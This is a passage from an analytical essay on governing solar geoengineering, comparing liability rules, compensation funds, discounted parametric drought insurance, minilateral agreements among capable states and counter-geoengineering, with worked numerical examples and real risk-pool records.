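Strict liability can also do better than Weitzman's vote, which ignores how strongly a country feels. Suppose again that E faces deadly heat and loses 2.5 for each degree of missing cooling. The vote still results in 0.4 °C of cooling, although 0.8 °C is now efficient. Under strict liability measured from ideal levels, E stops at 0.8 °C, because each additional degree saves it 2.5 but adds at most 2.25 to what it owes before that point and 3.0 after it. E pays A, B and C a total of 0.9, which covers their losses from too much cooling. It gains nothing by exaggerating its need,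 because its payment depends on the harm to others.

### Reynolds's design for large experiments

Most compensation proposals are about full deployment, but an earlier scheme covers large outdoor experiments. *An Economic Analysis of Liability and Compensation for Harm* (Reynolds, 2015) outlines an international agreement that would set rules for how such research is done and create a fund to compensate victims. States would be liable only indirectly and up to a limit, and a state that had met its duty of care could use that as a defence.

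If an experiment run by a university or agency with its government's approval harmed farmers abroad, the farmers' government could claim on their behalf, as Canada did after the satellite crash. The fund would pay the claim. The states that carry out or approve experiments would be the natural contributors, as oil importers pay for the oil funds. The researchers' government would itself owe money, up to a cap, only if it had failed to supervise them properly.

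The duty-of-care defence makes sense because research benefits more than the country that does it. Reynolds argues that the benefits, risks and incentives of these experiments differ from those of ordinary risky activities. A country that learns how particles affect the ozone layer produces knowledge that everyone can use, but under strict liability it alone would pay for any harm. It would then do too little research, for the same reason that E stops at 0.2 °C. With the defence, a government that follows the research rules can avoid liability, and the fund can still compensate the victims.

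It is sensible to start with compensation for experiments, since the sums would be smaller and no country would yet know how much it might owe later. Linking a particular loss to an experiment would be harder than linking it to full deployment, because a small amount of cooling is difficult to distinguish from ordinary weather. This is a reason to rely more on a fund than on lawsuits. In his 2019 chapter, Reynolds still supported a fund for research, but he offered only initial thoughts about deployment and acknowledged that states strongly resist paying compensation.

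### Did the cooling cause the drought?

Droughts would still occur after deployment, so a victim seeking compensation would have to show that the cooling was to blame. In *Ethical and Technical Challenges in Compensating for Harm Due to Solar Radiation Management Geoengineering*, the philosopher Toby Svoboda and the climate scientist Peter Irvine describe this as a severe obstacle. The climate varies a great deal naturally, some regions have poor weather records, and the effects are harder to detect in smaller areas. They think it would be virtually impossible to trace one person's skin cancer to ozone loss caused by the particles.

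Scientists can, however, estimate how much more likely an event has become. They run climate models many times with and without the particles, and compare the chance of a drought with the particles, P₁, to the chance without them, P₀. The fraction of attributable risk is then

1 − P₀/P₁

Suppose a severe drought strikes one year in 20 without deployment and one year in 8 with it. The fraction of the drought risk attributable to deployment is then 1 − 0.05/0.125, or 0.6. Many national courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, which corresponds to a fraction above 0.5. Horton and colleagues describe Japanese pollution cases in which courts paid victims in proportion to the probability that the defendant had caused the harm.

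Proportional payment is much better for deterrence than the 50% rule. If each drought costs 10 billion dollars, the particles add an expected 0.75 billion a year in losses. A deployer that pays 60% of the cost of each drought expects to pay that same amount. Under the 50% rule, it would pay for every drought in full, an average of 1.25 billion a year. If the particles raised the risk to only one year in 11, it would pay nothing under that rule, despite adding about 0.4 billion a year in expected losses.

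Attribution has advanced quickly since these early discussions. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025), Quilcaille and colleagues studied 213 heatwaves and found that about a quarter would have been virtually impossible without climate change. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Callahan and Mankin estimated the economic losses caused by individual companies' emissions, attributing between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat to Chevron. A court could apply the same method to solar geoengineering by removing the particles from the models instead of a company's emissions.

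These studies weaken the claim that attribution is impossible, but they concern heat, and complaints about solar geoengineering are most likely to be about rain. Scientists can link heat to climate change much more confidently than they can link drought or a failed monsoon. The upper end of the range for Chevron is also more than four times the lower end, which leaves much room for dispute.

Better models may not end the political argument. Brookings' *The fair compensation problem of geoengineering* points out that the particles might change El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world. Subtracting El Niño's effect from a country's losses could then leave out some of the harm the particles caused. A country's losses also depend on how well it prepared. Horton and colleagues are more optimistic, but they still expect some governments to make weak claims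 that nobody can disprove, and others to find experts who will dispute good ones.

Some proposals would pay for bad weather whatever its cause, so that no one has to prove geoengineering was responsible. *Multilateral Parametric Climate Risk Insurance* (Horton and Keith, 2019) proposes insurance that pays automatically when a measured index crosses a set value.

### Harm compared with what?

Even perfect attribution would not determine how much a victim should receive. Svoboda and Irvine contrast a historical baseline, under which compensation restores victims to their position just before deployment, with a counterfactual baseline, under which it puts them in the position they would have been in without deployment.

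They imagine a poor country that suffers a drought because of the cooling but would otherwise have faced a drastic rise in sea level. It might receive a large payment under the historical baseline but nothing under the counterfactual one, because the flooding would have been worse than the drought.

The historical baseline is simpler because scientists can observe it, but using it may make the deployer liable for damage that greenhouse gases would have done anyway. The counterfactual baseline fits the idea of causing harm better, but judges would have to decide what emissions would have been without the cooling. If they assume that governments would have cut emissions sharply, the world without cooling looks mild and claims grow, whereas many claims disappear under an assumption of high emissions.

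In the five-country example, harm at 1.5 °C comes to 3.0 if judges measure it from ideal levels and 2.5 if they measure it from no deployment. Switching from the first measure to the second reduces D's claim from 0.525 to 0.325. The choice of measure matters more at 0.8 °C, where C would receive 0.15 under the first and nothing under the second.

Another difficulty is that a few countries may gain from global warming, through longer growing seasons or ice-free ports. Cooling would remove these gains, so under the counterfactual baseline those countries seem entitled to compensation. Horton and colleagues discuss firms that have invested in Arctic oil because the ice is melting. Compensating an oil company for the return of the ice would be hard to defend, and a treaty would probably have to exclude such claims explicitly.

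Some losses are also beyond repair. Svoboda and Irvine give the examples of people who die and communities that have to abandon their way of life when they move. They add that offering compensation does not make it acceptable to harm someone, just as a developer may not demolish a house without permission and then pay the owner. These are good reasons not to treat a compensation fund as permission to deploy, but weaker reasons not to have one. Courts already award money for deaths, and those awards discourage carelessness even though they cannot undo the loss.

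### Who should pay?

Svoboda and Irvine consider three common answers and find a case against each:

- If the polluter pays, a poor island state that joined a deployment to survive rising seas would owe money to others.
- If those who benefit pay, a country that objected to the deployment would owe money because it happened to gain.
- If those who can afford it pay, a rich country that argued against the whole plan would have to cover the damage.

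They conclude that nobody yet knows which principle should govern compensation. Wong, Douglas and Savulescu (2014), in *Compensation for Geoengineering Harms and No-Fault Climate Change Compensation*, reply that the same puzzles arise with ordinary emissions, and with compensation for car accidents or medical injuries, yet governments run schemes for those harms anyway. Wong and colleagues suggest combining the principles and testing each combination against cases like the ones above. Under one such combination, a poor island state would pay less because it can afford less. Their reply answers the worry that compensation is uniquely difficult for geoengineering, although governments would still have to agree on a formula.

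*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (2025) proposes that anyone who wants to deploy solar geoengineering should first admit that some people will suffer, and promise to compensate those who can prove that deployment harmed them. Willners (2026), in *The Liability of Greenhouse Gas Emitters for Harm Due to Solar Geoengineering*, argues that emitters who do not deploy may also owe compensation, because they helped create the circumstances that led to deployment.

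This argument has some merit, especially if the deployer is a hot, poor country that emitted little. But sharing the cost of compensation also weakens deterrence. In the five-country example, if emitters paid for 90% of the harm, measured from ideal levels, E would pay for only 10% and would cool to 0.8 °C.

Those who benefit could also pool their gains and pay the losers, an idea that Brookings examines. At 0.4 °C of cooling, B, C, D and E each gain 0.1 compared with no cooling, and A loses 0.1. If each of the four gave A 0.025, A would be no worse off and they would keep three quarters of their gains. At 1.5 °C only E gains, by 0.375, while the others lose 2.5. The pool can cover all losses only up to about 0.69 °C, so it could compensate the losers from a moderate programme but not the larger losses under free driving.

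### Paying without asking about the cause

Wong and colleagues propose a general fund that would compensate people for climate-related harm whether it comes from solar geoengineering, greenhouse gases or nature, so it would not need to determine the cause. Their main argument is about fairness. Suppose one country suffers a drought because a neighbour sprayed particles, and another suffers an equally severe drought because a volcano erupted. Neither country could have prevented its drought, so Wong and colleagues think it would be unfair to help only the first.

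Many people think that someone harmed by another's deliberate act has a stronger claim than someone who is merely unlucky, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their view of fairness is controversial. A no-fault fund could still recognise the stronger claim by paying both countries quickly and leaving the one harmed by its neighbour's act free to seek more from that neighbour.

A free driver may still have a reason to hold back even if a fund pays for the damage. Suppose the fund covers every country's whole loss, from too little cooling as well as too much, and the five countries contribute equally. E's own loss is then fully covered, but E pays one fifth of the total loss, so it wants that total to be as small as possible and chooses 0.4 °C. E's payments fall when B, C and D get closer to what they want, so the fund rewards E for benefiting others, which a liability rule does not.

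This works only if the coverage is generous. If the fund covers less than about 62% of each loss, E cools beyond 0.4 °C, and if it covers less than about 31%, E cools to 1.5 °C. Wong and colleagues expect such a broad fund to be so expensive that it might offer only basic support, similar to social security. Full coverage would also give countries little reason to prepare for bad weather and a strong reason to overstate their losses, so the scheme would fail the honesty test.

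The UN's fund for loss and damage from climate change is the closest existing example. Governments agreed to create it in 2022, on terms that explicitly exclude liability and compensation. By late 2025, the United States had left the fund's board and governments had pledged less than a billion dollars, much less than a single bad monsoon could cost. Governments have so far been unwilling to pay for harm on this scale, even when they don't have to admit fault.

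### Would a powerful state accept a court?

All the liability rules fail the joining test because E does better outside them, where it gets 1.5 °C and loses nothing. Under strict liability it loses 0.325, compared with 0.275 under Weitzman's vote. When E's need is ten times stronger, strict liability works best for the world, but E's own loss and payments total 2.65.

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Horton, Smith and Keith think two states, the United States and China, could deploy solar geoengineering against strong opposition, and neither currently gives the court general consent. The United States withdrew its consent in the 1980s, while Nicaragua was suing it for supporting rebels and mining harbours. The United States lost the case and never paid compensation. In 2016, China rejected a tribunal's ruling on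 its claims in the South China Sea.

Weak states do not always pay either. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to compensate Britain for mine damage to two warships, but the two governments did not settle until 1992. When the winner is much weaker than the loser, it may have no way to enforce the award. In a dispute over online gambling, the World Trade Organization allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to 21 million dollars a year. Antigua could do little damage to such a large economy, and a decade later the two had still not settled.

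Horton and colleagues suggest that an international fund could reduce the need for enforcement, since a neutral body would pay victims without first collecting from the state responsible. A multilateral body could also accept liability itself if it had made the decision to deploy, although there is no precedent for this. But the fund would still need contributions, and a free driver that had acted alone could refuse to pay.

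The space treaty is the best reason for some optimism. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted strict and unlimited liability for damage on the ground. They did so for an activity they wanted to continue, when serious damage seemed unlikely and each could also be a victim. They also kept the right to reject an award. They might sign a solar geoengineering treaty on similar terms, particularly if they did so before knowing which country would want the most cooling. At that stage, a country's expected loss is 0.125 under strict liability, compared with 0.6 under free driving. But a treaty that lets the losing country reject the award would do little to restrain a free driver.

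A state might accept stronger compensation terms if it needed something from the countries it could harm. Reynolds notes that states could demand assurances of compensation before they agree not to oppose a deployment. A country like India, which China could hurt badly in return, might prefer promising compensation to facing that opposition. The United States or China would have much less reason to promise it.

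## Discounted climate insurance in exchange for consent

A court has to decide what caused a drought, and a no-fault fund gives countries a reason to overstate their losses. Parametric insurance avoids both problems because it pays according to a measurement. The contract names an index, such as rainfall over a growing season, and a threshold. If rainfall is below the threshold, the insurer pays a preset sum, usually within weeks and without inspecting the fields. The insurer pays the same amount whether the drought came from natural variation, greenhouse gases or particles in the stratosphere.

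Private insurers first sold these contracts to farmers in rich countries. Development agencies, led by the World Bank, then promoted them for poorer farmers and later for whole governments. Horton (2018) explains in *Parametric Insurance as an Alternative to Liability for Compensating Climate Harms* that the contracts give policyholders an incentive to reduce their losses. A government that builds irrigation keeps the full benefit, because its payout does not shrink when its losses do. The main drawback is basis risk, the chance that the index misses a real loss. Premiums are also higher than for ordinary insurance, because one drought can hit many policyholders at once.

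Horton and Keith proposed that states wanting to deploy solar geoengineering use this kind of insurance to win over states that object. The proponents would guarantee cheap cover to any state that wanted it, and buyers would promise not to obstruct deployment. Premiums would be based on the lower risk that the proponents expect with deployment. They would go into a fund under multilateral control, and the proponents would make up any shortfall. Policies might run for ten years or more.

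### How disagreement makes a bargain possible

Suppose a policy pays $100 million in any year of severe drought. Both sides think the chance of such a drought is 10% a year without deployment, so the break-even premium is $10 million. Proponents think deployment would cut the chance to 5%, while opponents think it would raise it to 15%. The proponents therefore offer the policy for $5 million.

An opponent that accepts expects to receive $15 million a year for a premium of $5 million, a net gain of $10 million. The proponents expect to pay out $5 million a year, which the premium covers. Both sides like the terms only because they disagree about the risk. If everyone expected a 15% chance of drought each year, the offer would be an open subsidy of $10 million a year. At an agreed 5%, the opponent would not fear extra droughts, so the proponents would have no such concern to address.

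The $10 million is the opponent's gain from the insurance policy alone, not its net gain from deployment, because it also expects deployment to bring more droughts. Suppose each drought costs it $150 million, of which the policy repays $100 million. With ordinary cover and no deployment, it pays a $10 million premium and bears an average of $5 million in uninsured losses each year. The table compares this $15 million total with its costs under the discounted policy.

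| Actual yearly risk with deployment | Proponents' average yearly cost per policy | Insured country's average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | $7.5 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 15% | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 20% | $15 million | 0 |

Horton and Keith argue that opponents may gain from the bargain whether or not the cooling works. In this example, opponents gain as long as the risk stays below 20%. Horton, Lefale and Keith accept in *Parametric Insurance for Solar Geoengineering* that even with cheap insurance, countries would be worse off if the outcome were much worse than expected. The payout also has to cover enough of the loss. If a drought cost more than $200 million, the policy would repay less than half of that cost, and an opponent expecting a 15% risk should refuse the bargain.

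### The cost of being overconfident

The scheme makes proponents put money behind their forecasts. If they believed the risk was 5% but claimed it was only 2% to make the technology look good, they would have to sell the policy for $2 million and would expect to lose $3 million a year on it. If the risk turned out to be 15%, as the opponents believe, the proponents would lose $10 million a year on a policy sold for $5 million. Horton and Keith therefore expect proponents to do more research before they make an offer. *Solar Geoengineering, Compensation, and Parametric Insurance* (Horton, Lefale and Keith, 2020) describes the guarantee as "effectively costless" for rich countries that are truly confident. A proponent that refused to give one would reveal some doubt.

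This discipline is real but fairly weak. Fifty such policies would cost overconfident proponents $500 million a year, while the cooling programme itself would cost tens of billions. A government desperate for cooling might sell at $5 million while privately expecting a 15% chance of a payout, and accept the loss as a cost of deployment. Its low price would then reflect eagerness to deploy rather than confidence.

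Payouts may also come late. An insured country has about a 20% chance of going ten years without a severe drought even if the opponents are right, and about a 60% chance if the proponents are right. It would therefore take a long time to tell from one country's record who had the better forecast, and the ministers who set the price might have left office by then.

Horton and Keith also consider whether a country that favours deployment might pretend to oppose it to get discounted insurance. They suggest reducing a state's say over deployment as it buys more of this insurance, but admit that this may be unfair because the poorest countries, which need the most insurance, would have the least influence. Offering everyone the same price removes most of the reason to pretend, but increases what proponents would have to pay if they are wrong.

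### The Pacific pool as a test

Horton, Lefale and Keith compared the proposal with a real sovereign risk pool, in which several governments buy parametric cover together. Pacific island states began insuring themselves this way in 2013, with help from the World Bank, against cyclones, earthquakes and tsunamis. The policies are meant to provide cash for the first weeks after a disaster, not to pay for rebuilding. For cyclones, the pool counted only 23% of the estimated damage as an emergency loss, and each government then chose how much of that to insure.

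By October 2020 the pool had paid out about $11 million, in three payments to Tonga and one to Vanuatu. Tonga received $1.3 million, equal to more than half of its government's contingency budget, within ten days of a cyclone in January 2014.

Two of the five original members, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, nevertheless left. An earthquake in the Solomon Islands in 2013 did too little damage to trigger a payment. Floods the next year didn't qualify either, because forecasters classed the storm that caused them as a tropical depression and the policy covered storms only if they were cyclones. Vanuatu received $1.9 million after Cyclone Pam in 2015, which was eight times its available emergency funds but only about 0.4% of its estimated losses of $450 million. It left after a 2018 storm, which mixed with volcanic ash to produce acid rain, did not qualify for a payout. The policies had worked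 as written, but governments had expected more from them. By 2020 only six of the 15 eligible countries had ever bought a policy.

A bigger difficulty for the proposal is that Japan, the World Bank and other donors paid at least 86% of the premiums for every member except the Cook Islands. A discount is worth little to a government that pays a seventh of the price or less. Horton and colleagues interpret Pacific governments' statements to mean that they would accept insurance as compensation for climate harm only if rich countries funded it and added it to existing disaster insurance. Most of the saving from lower premiums would then go to the donors.

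Horton and colleagues therefore moved the central bargain to the rich countries. Those in favour of deployment would predict a lower rate of premium support and promise sceptical donors to cover anything above it. They could also pass their own savings on to the islands as an extra payment. Horton and colleagues think this fits the distribution of power better, because rich sceptics could seriously harm a deploying country's interests and small islands could not. They acknowledge that it also leaves countries that already have little influence on the margins of the negotiations.

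The Pacific insurance pool was far too small for a discount to change any European government's position on solar geoengineering. In 2017–18 it consisted of five policies at $500,000 each, so halving the premiums would have saved the donors about a million dollars a year. Horton and colleagues assume a much larger scheme that also covers floods and droughts, but they found no estimates of its cost.

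### How far the pools have grown

The Pacific pool has recovered from its early departures. InsuranceAsia News reports that the pool issued 29 policies with $68 million of cover for the 2026–27 season, up from 22 policies and $52 million the season before. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu have both returned. The Solomon Islands received $500,000 after Cyclone Maila in April 2026, according to the Solomon Islands Government's *Solomon Islands Receives USD 500,000 PCRIC Payout Cyclone Maila assistance*. Fiji Global News reports that Vanuatu received $1.2 million after an earthquake struck 16 days into its new policy, which pays according to the estimated number of people affected.

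Tonga's government agreed in 2025 to pay $1 million towards its own premium, up from $70,000 in 2017. If other islands start paying this much, a discount will matter to them, and the original bargain between deployers and poorer states will look more plausible than it did in 2020.

The African Union's pool has paid more than $250 million in claims since 2014, according to African Risk Capacity's *Fight Against Climate Change* (2026). Jain's *ARC Ltd. posts largest profit since inception in 2025 at $13.5m* (2026) reports that in 2025 the pool made nine payouts worth $21.4 million, took in $48.6 million in premiums and earned its largest profit so far. African governments have traditionally paid their own premiums, which suits the original proposal better, although an African Development Bank programme now offers support to 16 countries.

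The oldest and largest pool, run by the company CCRIF, serves 23 governments in the Caribbean and Central America. It has paid $483 million since 2007, and its cover reached $1.44 billion in 2025, according to Captive International's *CCRIF reports record payouts in 2025*. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica that October, CCRIF paid the government $91.9 million within 14 days. The Inter-American Development Bank estimates that Jamaica's layered arrangements made up to $662 million available after the storm, so the pool supplied about a seventh.

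These sums are useful for small states, but not enough to buy the consent of a large one. Horton, Parker and Keith assumed in their survey of liability that a badly affected Indonesia might lose about $10 billion a year. If Indonesia shared the opponents' fears in the drought example, it would need cover for at least half of that loss, or $5 billion, but the Caribbean pool's largest permitted policy is $200 million.

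### When the index misses a disaster

Malawi paid about $5 million for drought insurance from the African pool. In 2016 it declared a national emergency, with 6.7 million people short of food, but the pool's model initially showed that no payout was due. ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* blames defects in the model, data and process. The pool later recalibrated the model and agreed to pay $8.1 million, according to Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated*.

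Something similar happened in Fiji in April 2026. Cyclone Vaianu fell just short of the threshold, but the Pacific pool's board approved an exceptional payment of $550,000 (Fiji Ministry of Finance, 2026). Both decisions were humane, but they show how hard it is to refuse a country that has plainly suffered. If proponents of solar geoengineering faced the same pressure whenever an event fell just short of the threshold, their costs would be less predictable, and disputes about the index could replace disputes about causes.

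Solar geoengineering might also make an index less accurate. Designers use past weather to estimate how much harm a given shortage of rain will do. A cooler world with less rain would also have less evaporation, so the same shortage could do less damage to crops. Insurance based on rainfall alone would then pay out too often, and other changes in the weather could make it pay out too rarely. The parties could agree to revise the formula regularly, but they would have to renegotiate the deal each time.

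### When many claims arrive together

Insurers normally rely on disasters striking different customers in different years, but regional pools can rely on this only partly. The 2024 El Niño drought hit Malawi, Mozambique, Zambia and Zimbabwe together, and InsuranceNewsNet put the African pool's expected payouts to the four at about $62 million. That is slightly more than the record $60 million that Zawya reported the pool paid to all its members in 2022.

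The Caribbean pool depends on its members not all being hit at once. According to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026), if every policy for 2024–25 had paid its maximum, the pool would have owed about $920 million after reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Its reserves in May 2026 were $141 million. Such a year is extremely unlikely with ordinary storms and earthquakes, so holding reserves this small is not reckless. Four regional pools agreed in March 2026 to work on joint reinsurance, which would spread losses from storms in one ocean across members elsewhere.

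Insuring countries in different regions reduces the fund's risk less if a single programme changes rainfall around the world. Suppose twenty countries each hold the $100 million drought policy at the discounted price, and their premiums bring in a total of $100 million a year. If the cooling reduced rainfall enough to trigger all twenty policies in the same year, the fund would owe $2 billion, or twenty years of premiums. Private reinsurers would probably charge heavily for this risk or refuse it, so the guarantee would depend on the proponents' treasuries.

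By the time such a bill arrived, the cooling would be under way and the insured states would have cooperated for years. A proponent government might then refuse to pay if it thought the opponents could no longer organise themselves. Proponents could make their promise more believable by depositing a large sum with the fund before they deployed. The insured states have a better reason to comply, because a state that started obstructing again would lose its discount. That reason would be weakest just after a disaster that the index had missed.

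### Opponents who cannot be bought and opponents nobody needs to buy

Some objections are unrelated to the risk of drought. A government may think it wrong to interfere with nature on this scale, or fear that cooling will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Horton and Keith do not claim that insurance answers either objection. They expect most states to act on their interests, which is a reasonable guess about governments in general. But many of the countries calling for a non-use agreement object to the decision process itself, which cheaper premiums would not change.

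The earliest discussions in the Pacific support the same conclusion. At a 2013 workshop in Fiji, participants worried that the effects were poorly understood, that affected people would be excluded and that research would slide into deployment. People interviewed in the Solomon Islands were "deeply reluctant and highly conditional" about the technology and wanted someone to be accountable if it went wrong. Parametric insurance can pay quickly because nobody has to accept responsibility, so it would provide money without the accountability they wanted.

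The scheme passes the joining test only when opponents already have some power over the free driver. Proponents have a reason to buy consent only from states that could otherwise make deployment costly, for example through sanctions. Horton and Keith say that credible opposition needs at least one strong state. Drought insurance is worth most to poor countries, whose consent a deployer may not need, and least to rich countries that could retaliate. In the five-country example, E has no reason to offer the insurance if no other country can obstruct it, because it then loses nothing by staying outside the scheme.

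### Who decides how much to cool?

Horton and Keith have in mind a moderate programme that would halve the growth in heating from greenhouse gases and other causes. But the promise not to obstruct does not itself limit the amount of cooling, so an insured state could find that it had consented to much more than it expected.

Proponents have some reason for restraint because they must pay out on the policies. Suppose E charges a premium fixed in advance and promises to repay a share of each other country's loss, whether from too little cooling or too much. E then pays out less when the others lose less. Moving from 0.2 to 0.4 °C of cooling benefits E and leaves the others' combined loss unchanged, so E continues. Beyond 0.4 °C, each further degree adds 1.0 to their combined loss and reduces E's own loss by only 0.25. If the policies repay more than a quarter of each loss, E therefore stops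 at 0.4 °C, the efficient level. Under strict liability, it would stop at 0.2 °C.

This result depends on much more generous cover than governments have now. E cools by 0.6 °C if the policies repay between an eighth and a quarter of each loss, by 0.8 °C if they repay between a twelfth and an eighth, and by the full 1.5 °C if they repay less than a twelfth, or about 8%. Vanuatu's payout after Cyclone Pam was 0.4% of its losses. With so little cover, opponents would need a contract that set a maximum level of cooling and released them from their promise if the proponents exceeded it. The two sides would have to negotiate that maximum separately, and the proponents would accept a low one only if they still feared obstruction.

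## Agreements among a few capable states

Discounted insurance would win consent only from states that could otherwise make deployment costly. A minilateral agreement deals with those states directly. The few governments able to cool the planet, or to stop others from cooling it, would agree on how much to cool it, and no other state would have to sign.

### Why a few signatures might be enough

A treaty on emissions needs nearly every large emitter, because each one that stays out keeps adding to the warming. Lloyd and Oppenheimer (2014), in *On the Design of an International Governance Framework for Geoengineering*, point out that a large country can stay out of a solar geoengineering treaty without weakening it, as long as it does not deploy. A country with no means of deploying cannot exceed the agreed level whether it signs or not.

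Parson and Ernst (2013), in *International Governance of Climate Engineering*, estimate, mostly on logistical grounds, that about a dozen states could carry out solar geoengineering despite strong opposition. Lasting cooling takes millions of tonnes of material a year. The aircraft, balloons or ships that deliver it would be easy to see and would depend on bases that an opponent could bomb. A deploying state therefore needs the money to run its programme and the military strength to protect it. The number of such states falls as opposition hardens, and Horton, Smith and Keith later narrowed the list to the United States and China.

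### Who would belong and how they would decide

Lloyd and Oppenheimer propose a body of thirty or fewer states, chosen because they could deploy solar geoengineering and have a strong interest in limiting climate change. Vulnerable countries that cannot deploy it would fill temporary, rotating seats through regional groups such as the Alliance of Small Island States. By default, each member would have one vote and a veto, though Lloyd and Oppenheimer expect powerful states to bargain for more.

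The members would begin with joint research and a temporary moratorium on deployment. The agreement would have little legal force at first, because governments rarely accept strict obligations when they know little about the effects of deployment. As knowledge improved, the group could admit more states and bind them more firmly. It might eventually allow deployment after a supermajority vote.

Some treaties have grown in this way. The Montreal Protocol on ozone began with 24 signatories and now covers nearly every country. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and others can gain a vote by doing substantial research there. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent. It allows only some of its members to have nuclear weapons, and India has refused to join largely for that reason.

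Lloyd and Oppenheimer also expect a small group to disagree less, but this depends on who is in it. The G20, one of the forums that Parson and Ernst suggest, includes Russia, India and Saudi Arabia. In Bakalova and Belaia's calibration, Russia wanted no cooling, while India and Saudi Arabia wanted more than the group's best level.

Parson and Ernst, who call their ideas preliminary, would divide decisions between two bodies. A political body would authorise a programme, perhaps by supermajority and with separate approval from the nations most affected, and state the effects it expected. A technical body would then monitor the results and could quickly change or stop the programme if they were worse than expected. Parson and Ernst also think the system must be able to threaten and use force in extreme cases. A group of great powers would have that ability, whereas Weitzman's assembly would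 have to rely on others for it.

As a first step, capable governments could provisionally suspend any claim to a legal right to deploy above a certain scale. The Antarctic Treaty did something similar with territorial claims. The group could also link cooling to emissions, for example by excluding states that miss their targets from deployment decisions. Parson (2013) examined four such links and thought they were more likely to work if cooling began early and at low intensity than if governments reserved it for an emergency.

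The two designs differ on when to negotiate a treaty. Parson and Ernst report a consensus among early writers that formal talks would be premature, because governments might lock in bad rules or adopt a broad ban. Lloyd and Oppenheimer want to start early, before any state has invested heavily. Their case seems stronger if the aim is to restrain a free driver, because a state is more likely to sign before it knows that it wants the most cooling. A weak agreement that members can revise also reduces the risk of locking in bad rules.

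### A pact between two of the five countries

Suppose only two of the five countries, D and E, can deploy, and they apply Weitzman's rule between themselves with half the votes each. Half the votes is enough to force a decrease but not an increase, so they settle on D's ideal level, 0.8 °C.

E loses 0.175 compared with acting alone, and D gains 0.525, so any payment from D to E between those amounts leaves both better off. When A and B were the likely payers, each had a reason to wait for the other, but D can afford the whole payment and no other member can make it instead. D can also pay in instalments and check that E complies, because if the planet cools more than they agreed and D has not caused it, E must have. The pact passes the joining, compliance and funding tests. It passes the honesty test only if D offers a fixed price, since E could otherwise exaggerate its loss to get more of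 D's gain.

The summed loss for all five countries falls from 3.0 to 1.075, which is still well above the lowest possible loss of 0.575. The result depends on which countries are capable:

| States able to deploy | Level under Weitzman's rule (°C) | Summed loss | Share of avoidable loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E alone | 1.5 | 3.000 | 0% |
| D and E | 0.8 | 1.075 | 79% |
| C, D and E | 0.6 | 0.725 | 94% |
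| B and E | 0.4 | 0.575 | 100% |
| A and E | 0.2 | 0.625 | 98% |

A pact works well for the world if at least one member wants only moderate cooling, because otherwise the group has little reason to stop near the efficient level. The voting rule also matters, since choosing the midpoint between their preferred levels would take D and E to 1.15 °C.

Allocating votes by population would work badly in a pact between the United States and China. The United States has about a fifth of the two countries' combined population, less than the quarter it would need to force a decrease in cooling. If China wanted more cooling than the United States did, it could set the level it preferred, as if there were no pact.

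If both countries want less cooling than is best for the group, as in Bakalova and Belaia's calibration, a pact between them could make the outcome worse. If only A and B could deploy, B would set the efficient level of 0.4 °C without an agreement, and Weitzman's rule would reduce it to the 0.2 °C that A prefers.

The two governments may also care about more than the temperature. *The chimera of cooperative climate intervention* (2026), a conference paper, disputes the assumption that solar geoengineering is primarily a climate intervention. Rivals that see the fleet and its bases as military assets may be unable to agree on them even if they want the same climate.

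### If opponents could warm the planet

D has to pay E because it cannot cancel E's cooling. Counter-geoengineering would let D cancel it. A country might spray a substance that neutralises the particles or makes them clump together and fall, or it might release warming gases. Nobody has developed either method. In Parker's model, where each country either acts or does not, the threat of counter-geoengineering alone deters the free driver.

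Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, let two countries choose how much to cool or warm. Each country's yearly loss is

(b/2)(ideal level − actual level)² + (c/2)(own effort)²

The first part is the harm from having the wrong temperature, and the second is the cost of deployment. For two economies the size of the United States, Heyen and colleagues set b at $17.95 billion, c at $8.35 billion, and the average of the two ideal levels at 2.1 °C.

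Suppose the keen country wants 2.9 °C of cooling and the reluctant one wants 1.3 °C. If neither can warm the climate, the keen country cools by about 2.0 °C and the reluctant one does nothing. If warming is possible, the reluctant country starts warming because the first small amount costs almost nothing. The keen country responds with more cooling, and both end up spending heavily to offset each other's efforts. Under joint deployment, they would choose the level with the lowest combined loss and share the work equally.

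| Outcome | Net cooling (°C) | Keen country's loss ($bn a year) | Reluctant country's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving | 1.98 | 24.0 | 4.1 | 28.1 |
| Clash | 1.70 | 40.5 | 4.6 | 45.1 |
| Joint deployment | 1.88 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 19.7 |

The clash is worse for both countries than free driving. The reluctant country still refuses joint deployment, because it would have to pay for half of a programme larger than it wants. A moratorium, in which both countries promise not to cool or warm the climate, would be much worse here, with a combined loss of about 91 billion dollars.

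What happens depends on how far apart the two ideal levels are. The formulas in the paper give these results for the calibrated values:

| Gap between ideal levels (°C) | Only cooling possible | Warming also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.8 | Too little cooling | Too little cooling |
| 0.8 to 1.9 | Free driving | Clash |
| 1.9 to 2.0 | Free driving | Joint deployment |
| 2.0 to 3.6 | Joint deployment | Joint deployment |
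| 3.6 to 4.0 | Joint deployment | Moratorium |
| Over 4.0 | Free driving | Moratorium |

(If the two ideal levels are almost identical, the countries deploy jointly in both cases.)

For gaps between 2.0 and 3.6 °C, the countries would deploy jointly without the threat, because the keen country welcomes help with the cost. The threat brings about joint deployment only for gaps between 1.9 and 2.0 °C. Above 4.0 °C, the threat replaces free driving with a moratorium, which is better for the two countries together only if the gap exceeds about 5.8 °C.

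This rather bleak result depends on two assumptions. One is that when both treaties are stable and the countries disagree about which is better, they choose a moratorium. Joint deployment is also stable at every gap above 1.9 °C, and if the countries chose it instead, counter-geoengineering would look much more useful.

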